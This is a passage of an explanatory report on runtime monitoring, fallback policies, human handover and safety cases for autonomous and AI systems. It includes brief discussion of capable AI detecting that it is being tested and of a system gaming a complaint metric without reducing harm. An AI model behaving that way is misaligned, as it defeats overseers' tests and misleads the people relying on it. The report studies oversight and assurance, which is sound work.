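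4. *Stop.* Nobody orders anything until a person has found the cause.

Dai and colleagues tie three responses to how long a problem lasts. A single breach of a hard threshold narrows the permitted actions, a persistent breach brings in the conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires human authorisation. This makes sense for drift, but some single events need the strongest response immediately. For example, if the stock records are wrong, the reorder rule will order the wrong amount too.

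The trigger for lifting a restriction should differ from the trigger for imposing it. In the table of signals, the limit on order size starts when free space falls below 10 units and ends when free space exceeds 20. With a single threshold of 10, the limit could turn on and off every day as free space moved between 9 and 11. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*, and Larwood and colleagues recommend it for displays that would otherwise flicker between red and green.

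An agent may resume after a fix that didn't work. The monitor can detect this sooner if both CUSUM sums start at half the threshold instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, with a threshold of 5, this *head start* cuts the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35. The average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 observations to 430.

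### Can the fallback take over from here?

A fallback policy that works from a normal starting point may fail in the situation that triggered the alarm. Suppose the warehouse has 15 units in stock and the agent has already ordered 60 more. A reorder rule that counts only the units in stock will order another 65 to reach 80. If everything arrives before any sales, the warehouse will have 140 units but room for only 80. The rule should also count units already on order, in which case it would order nothing.

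Even a correct fallback rule can't undo the agent's earlier commitments. If the agent has bought 150 units and the supplier refuses to cancel, no fallback can keep the stock within the limit. Similarly, if the agent has spent 49,800 dollars of its 50,000-dollar daily cap, the reorder rule can't buy even 60 units at 6 dollars each. The agent's limits therefore have to preserve the fallback's options, for example by keeping stock plus outstanding orders at or below 80 and setting aside 500 dollars a day that only the fallback may spend. Backup manoeuvres for cars and aircraft rely on the same idea.

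Testers can check the fallback by saving the system's state at each alarm during stress tests and starting the fallback from there. If the fallback breaks no limits in 300 independent trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure probability for the mix of states tested.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping an autonomous system also has later consequences. A warehouse with 60 units in stock and a daily demand of 40 can stop ordering for an hour without trouble, but if ordering doesn't resume, it will run out on the second day. An aircraft can't stop in the air. For power grids, Dai and colleagues list three fallbacks: more cautious dispatch, automatic protection and, as a last resort, controlled disconnection of customers.

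For Bainbridge, the right response to a failure depends on the cost of shutting down and how fast the failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can run by itself for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She writes that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

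A handover can work only if the remaining safety margin lasts long enough for the system to detect the problem and alert a person, and for that person to understand it and act. The car in the earlier braking example had 6.7 metres to spare at 20 metres per second. It would use that up in a third of a second, which is too little time for a person to help.

### The cost of asking a person

Human review takes time, and people can make good decisions worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's decision is badly wrong, $L$ the resulting loss, and $q$ the probability that a reviewer catches the mistake. Let $c$ be the cost of the review and the delay, $r$ the probability that the reviewer spoils a good decision, and $M$ the loss when that happens. Asking a person is worthwhile if

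$$p\,q\,L > c + (1-p)\,r\,M.$$

With $L = 20{,}000$ dollars, $q = 0.9$, $c = 30$, $r = 0.02$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the agent should ask whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.28%.

The value of $q$ depends on how many cases the reviewer receives, although the formula treats it as fixed. Suppose 200 of a day's orders look slightly unusual and four of them are bad, including three among the 20 most suspicious. A buyer who carefully reviews just those 20 and catches 90% of the bad ones will catch 2.7 on average, while one who rushes through all 200 and catches 30% will catch 1.2. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the handover rule as a policy to optimise, with limits on delay and human workload.

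### Why a human override can fail

Bainbridge describes several ways automation makes it harder for a person to take over. Skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may control it as clumsily as a beginner. Something is usually wrong with the process when the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than normal.

The operator also has to know what the process is doing. People who controlled plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm has no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

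Watching for rare failures is difficult too. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the automation because it decides better than people do, a person may have no good way to judge its decisions.

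Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that these problems also apply to AI. According to her *automation conundrum*, the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when needed. Slides published by the National Academies, based on a 2013 meta-analysis, also show that people's awareness of the situation falls as the degree of automation rises, even while the automation works well.

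Endsley cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand the automation and work with it correctly. The count shows that the problem is real, but it doesn't give a failure rate because it leaves out the flights on which pilots took over successfully.

People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Across 37 studies, Endsley found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they did on objective measures. An overseer's assurance that everything is under control is therefore weak evidence that it is. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% said they relied on it too much.

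AI adds two difficulties. After an update, a learned system may fail in different situations from those its overseer has come to expect. People also tend to start from an AI system's recommendation and look for reasons to agree or disagree, so their review isn't an independent check. A buyer who sees "order 70" will probably find 70 more reasonable than a buyer who had to choose a number before seeing the recommendation.

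Most of this evidence comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars. A buyer who approves orders has more time than a pilot, so the effects may be weaker. But the buyer may review hundreds of routine orders for every bad one, and attention fades in that kind of work.

### Making a takeover more likely to succeed

To give the person more time, the trigger should come well before the limit, and the fallback should run while they find out what happened. The supply manager can then spend an hour reading the log without leaving the warehouse short of stock. Bainbridge suggests that operators of faster systems can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are almost automatic.

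One late truck might set off separate alarms for stock, spending and order variance. Software can reduce the number of alarms by grouping these into one message that names the likely common cause. Operators also need an alarm for when the monitor itself stops working, since a failed monitor is as silent as one that has found no problems.

Reviewers need monitoring as well. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in what people accept. If a buyer approves every order within three seconds, the approval step probably has no effect. Overload can cause even experts to make mistakes when no AI is involved. Larwood and colleagues cite a December 2023 incident in which a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it declared a fuel emergency.

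Bainbridge recommends that operators practise by taking manual control for a short period in every shift, or by training on a simulator where that isn't possible. The buyer could place one day's orders by hand each week. Since nobody can simulate unknown faults, training should teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least experience of failure.

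Bainbridge thinks that artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert would be a mistake because they would stop trusting it. Planting fake errors in a live system to keep reviewers alert carries the same risk. Drills on a copy of the system avoid this, although people know they are being tested and may pay more attention than usual.

The plan should name in advance a person with authority to decide, a deputy, and a default if neither answers. The agent should never resume just because nobody has replied. For example, if the supply manager hasn't replied within an hour, the reorder rule continues and the agent stays off.

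All these remedies can backfire. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make the problem worse to the field's standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation. A company that adds an alarm and a checklist after every incident could leave its operators no time to look at the process. The company should therefore check whether each new alarm leads to useful action and remove those that don't.

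### Monitoring and handover in the school-bus case

Waymo's trouble with school buses, described earlier, involved both monitoring and handover. Eleven weeks passed in autumn 2025 between the faulty software release and the first installation of the corrected version. Waymo may have noticed the problem well before then, but Austin's school district alone was counting more than one violation a week on average.

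A control chart is the wrong tool for an event that should never happen, such as a car passing a stopped school bus, because one confirmed case is enough to trigger a response. The operator could respond without suspending its whole service, for instance by keeping its cars away from school-bus routes at the beginning and end of the school day until it has found and fixed the cause.

A handover failed in January 2026. A car had correctly stopped for a bus, but it drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The car was in a safe state before the handover, and waiting longer would have done little harm.

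This suggests that a remote assistant should always be able to make the car more cautious, but should need confirmation from the car's sensors or a second person before releasing it from a stop. The rule would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus that had already turned off its lights. It would also need exceptions for places where staying stopped is dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

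## Judging a claim that a system is assured

Regulators, buyers and reviewers mostly encounter these methods through claims in a supplier's documentation, for example that a car's safety filter provably prevents collisions with stationary obstacles. The theorem behind the earlier braking example proves only that a car will not reach the obstacle if it starts with enough room, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and knows its distance and speed. Each of those conditions needs its own evidence, and so does the claim that the car's software correctly implements the filter described in the theorem.

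### The links of a guarantee

| Link | Evidence to ask for | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule's verdict on known cases, including past incidents | "The car obeys all traffic laws" |
| Model of the world | Measured braking on wet and icy roads, and how often conditions fall outside the model | "We use a standard vehicle model" |
| Sensing | The largest errors in real use, and how long they last | An average accuracy |
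| Theorem or test | The exact statement with its assumptions, or the number of trials, how testers chose them, and every failure | "Formally verified" or "millions of simulated miles" |
| Software | A trace from each requirement to the code, the slowest response time, and all changes since the tests | A proof about the design only |
| Authority to intervene | Drills that show who or what can override the system, and how fast | "There is a human in the loop" |

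The weak answers may all be true, but the reviewer can't learn from them when the link would fail or how often. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, advises authorities to ask early what a system should not be used for. It also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the software link into three checks. The specifications must match the requirements, the code must match the specifications, and any code beyond the requirements must be harmless. A mathematics library is a typical source of extra code, because engineers may need only its trigonometric functions but install all of it.

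A reviewer who checks each link separately can miss a failure that arises between links, as in the school-bus case. Reviewers should therefore ask which links a proposed update affects, even if the supplier changed only one component.

### Putting numbers on the links

Suppose the braking theorem is flawless, but its assumption about the brakes fails in one operating hour in 1,000 because of ice or worn tyres. If half of those hours lead to harm, the risk is

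$$0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.0005 \text{ per hour},$$

or 5 in 10,000, however sound the proof is under the assumption. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day would cause harm about once a day.

With several links, the risk in any hour is at most

$$p_0 + \sum_i p_i h_i.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of harm while every link holds, $p_i$ is the probability that link $i$ fails, and $h_i$ is the probability that such a failure leads to harm. The sum is an upper limit because two links can fail in the same hour.

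| Link (invented figures) | Fails in one hour in | Share that leads to harm | Risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 1,000 | 50% | 0.0005 |
| Sensing | 10,000 | 10% | 0.00001 |
| Software | 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.0000005 |

Removing every software fault would lower the total by only 0.1%. If the car instead detected 99% of the hours with poor braking early enough to slow down, the risk from the brakes would fall to 0.000005, and sensing would become the largest item. A reviewer can use such a table to decide where to ask for more evidence.

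An assumption's failure rate is also easier to measure than the rate of harm. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 hours without a braking shortfall support an upper limit of one shortfall per 1,000 hours, provided those hours include winter.

### Why a clean record is not enough

Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected over the combined operating life of all airliners of one type, which is about 100 million to a billion flights. The target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour comes from this requirement, and showing that a system meets it by testing alone would take the 115,000 years mentioned earlier.

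Cars may need similar figures. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the United States has slightly more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, or about three per 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near good enough for the public. A hundredfold improvement would mean about three fatal accidents per billion hours.

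Aircraft do reach such rates, because engineers have other evidence besides tests. They examine the design until they are confident that it contains no serious faults, and then test it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines the two. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that a system has no fault that could cause the failure, and that otherwise it fails with an unknown probability $q$ per hour. After $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $m$ such hours is

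$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,(1-q)^{n+m}}{0.95 + 0.05\,(1-q)^{n}}.$$

The method is conservative because it uses the value of $q$ that gives the lowest result, which is about 96% for $m = 10n$. Without the prior confidence, the reasoning behind the 50–50 rule gives only about 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that 10,000 hours of testing can support the first 100,000 hours of operation, and that each failure-free year can then support the next.

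But most of the 96% comes from the prior confidence. With no tests, the figure would already be at least 95%. If reviewers were only 50% confident that the system had no fault, the same clean record would give about 60%. The reasons for the prior confidence therefore need the closest review. Bloomfield and Rushby believe nobody can currently understand a learned component well enough to justify a high figure.

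The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the past, so it is less reliable after a software update or in a new operating area. One failure ends the clean record. In aviation, airlines and regulators then investigate the cause and correct it across the fleet, sometimes grounding every aircraft of that model, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

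A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The top claim for the braking filter might be that, in its approved area, the car causes harm by hitting a stationary obstacle less than once in a million hours.

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
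|---|---|---|
| The car cannot reach an obstacle while the model holds | Proof | How often the model fails |
| The car detects poor braking conditions and slows down in time | Simulation, checked on a test track | Conditions nobody simulated |
| Poor braking conditions occur in at most one hour in 1,000 | Field data | Next winter's weather |
| The code carries out the formula in time | Code analysis and timing tests | Later updates |

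A proof covers every state in the model, including those no test has reached. Simulation covers whatever departures from the model engineers have thought of. Field data show how common those departures are and sometimes reveal new ones.

The numbers must also be consistent. At a risk of 0.0005 per hour, the car would have to detect 99.8% of the dangerous hours to meet the top claim, even if every other link were perfect. To support that rate, testers would need about 1,500 independent simulated cases without a miss, and the cases would have to resemble real icy roads. A safety case that reports 200 successful simulations doesn't have enough evidence for the detection rate, however good its proof is.

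Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to argue against a safety case as well as check its parts. One way to do this is to ask what observation would show each claim to be false, and whether anyone has looked for it.

### Assuring the AI or guarding it

Engineers disagree about which part of a system the safety case should rely on, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe two positions. In the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers try to assure the AI component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. In the *dependability* perspective, they trust the component as little as possible and put simpler, better-understood systems around it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability perspective and criticise trustworthiness work for often failing to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed.

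Guarding is the better choice for limits that a program can check from reliable records, such as the spending cap. But a guard for a car needs the positions of other vehicles, which usually come from a learned vision system.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and propose several layers of guards. The first layer may contain some AI, and simpler or different systems guard it, down to conventional software. They also recommend *diversity*, the use of components that are unlikely to fail together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 cases. If the misses are independent, both fail once in a million cases. If one miss in ten has a shared cause, such as heavy snow, both fail about once in 10,000. Assuming independence can therefore change the estimated rate of joint failure a hundredfold, so reviewers should ask for tests in which both sensors faced the same bad conditions.

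If a guard needs perception, somebody still has to assure a learned component, even when the system has several layers and different sensors. That component may be smaller, though, and have a narrower task.

### What three industries accept

| Industry | Established evidence | Guidance for AI and its status |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Traceable requirements, code checks and a safety assessment | ASTM F3269-21 in force; ED-324/ARP6983 in draft; EASA rules proposed |
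| Road vehicles | Hazard analysis under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, with tests and simulation | ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 |
| Power grids | Studies of listed equipment failures, under TPL-001 in North America | EU duties for AI in critical infrastructure from December 2027 |

#### Aviation

Each piece of code in conventional aircraft software must be traceable to a requirement. A learned model can't be traced this way because its behaviour comes from data. *ED-324* (*ARP6983* in the United States) is meant to fill this gap with checks on the data, the training process and the finished model.

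According to SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition of their standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's software levels, A and B, so it would not cover a function whose failure could bring down an aircraft. The slides gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's project page, *WG-114*, now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, so a supplier's claim of compliance today can only refer to a draft.

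EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance that extends to advanced automation with little or no human involvement. Under this guidance, the amount of evidence needed depends on how much the AI is relied on. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

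*Runtime assurance* takes the guarding approach. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, describes how to use an unassured function, such as a learned autopilot, inside an assured enclosure with four parts:

- The *input manager* checks whether incoming data are consistent.
- The *safety monitor* watches the aircraft, the autopilot or both.
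- The *recovery function* can keep the aircraft in a safe state.
- The *switch* passes on the commands of either the autopilot or the recovery function, as the monitor selects.

The monitor acts at a threshold derived from the safety limit. If the aircraft crosses the limit itself, the whole arrangement has failed. The four parts have to meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the autopilot does not, so engineers can improve it after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

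A reviewer should ask about *coverage*, the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. If the monitor covers 98% of the expected conditions and the recovery function covers 95%, both could work in as few as 93%. ASTM wrote its standard mainly for unmanned aircraft and still lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard sets out an architecture and its requirements, but a supplier still has to verify the finished system.

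#### Road vehicles and power grids

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faulty electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognise an unusual vehicle. Work under ISO 21448 relies heavily on experiments and simulation. Bloomfield and Rushby note that these are often massive but still incomplete, and that critics want to add formal methods because they can in principle cover every case within a stated context. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI in road vehicles.

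Reviewers rely more on evidence gathered after launch for cars than for airliners. In the Waymo case, the regulator acted on incidents that had already happened on public roads. Such incidents give reviewers real data, but students and other road users bear the risk while the data accumulate.

Grid planners have the most concrete test, since a plan either survives the listed equipment failures or does not. But passing an N-1 study does not show that an AI dispatcher will choose sensible outputs after a failure, or rule out a faulty update affecting many controllers at once. The reviewer needs separate evidence on both points.

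Under changes to the EU AI Act that took effect in July 2026, duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports. For motor vehicles and civil aviation, the Act instead relies mainly on each industry's own legislation for AI requirements.

### Guarantees for general-purpose AI

Aircraft and cars have fairly clear tasks. A general-purpose AI system might write software, advise a patient and negotiate a contract on the same day. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend quantitative guarantees to such systems. They argue that tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour by very capable AI, especially if a system can detect that it is being tested. Their proposal has three components:

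- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

When a language model translates a program from C to Rust, the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The verifier can check each translation, so no proof about the language model itself is necessary.

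Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. On their scale for verifiers, informal testing is level 1 and automated searches for failures are levels 4 and 5. Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier measures how much it has not yet covered, level 9 gives a reliable limit on the failure probability, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

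#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Medical advice affects a patient's body, family and later decisions, and no existing model predicts all of that. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a system proven safe in the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

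With an error probability of one in 1,000 per hour, the guarantee is about 98% after a day, but only 37% after 1,000 hours. The formula makes the doubt explicit but doesn't reduce it, and somebody still has to estimate $\varepsilon$, which is hardest in new situations.

People are especially hard to predict, so a model can list a set of things a person might do, and the verifier can require the system to be safe for each one. But if the set is very wide, almost no useful answer will pass, because some user could misuse even an explanation of how to sharpen a knife.

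Another, less convincing reply is that an AI system can only carry out a complicated dangerous plan if it can predict the world reliably, so if it can carry out such a plan, accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might follow. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, in a form people cannot inspect.

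Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to write one even when it is too weak to support a guarantee.

#### Can anyone specify harm?

Whether advice is harmful depends on facts far outside the conversation, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can use a measurable substitute, such as user complaints, but a capable system may reduce complaints without reducing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

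One proposed approach is to specify the result for a whole system when its parts are hard to define. For example, a specification can require that a car not hit anyone, even if nobody can define a correctly recognised pedestrian. Another is to set a deliberately strict rule that also forbids some harmless actions. A third is to start with narrow goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Narrow goals are the strongest of these approaches, but they protect only against particular harms and leave a general assistant unverified.

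They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help write and criticise these specifications. The first point is fair, but a developer who promises only careful testing needs a less complete specification than one who promises a guarantee. Specifications written with AI may also contain mistranslated rules, the problem described earlier, so people still have to review them.

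#### Where the research stands

Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal speculative. No one has yet produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose system in open-ended use, and the proofs for language models described earlier cover much smaller claims. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the proof writing. This can be fairly safe, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof even if finding it took an enormous search.

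The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work in this direction since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop machine learning for the programme because its director at the time expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

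The programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where specifications are clearer. The precedent is good, since formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* website lists eight new projects, worth £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct.

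This goal is different from a guarantee for a general assistant, and more achievable. The new thesis attributes the change to faster AI progress and weaker prospects for agreement, so the change is not evidence that the original method failed. But it leaves that method largely untested on the systems where Dalrymple and colleagues consider it most necessary.

Ammann expects people to spend more time on specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. A buyer would also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system delivered and not to another version. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and still lists as an open question how much its tools can gain from AI agents of uncertain reliability.
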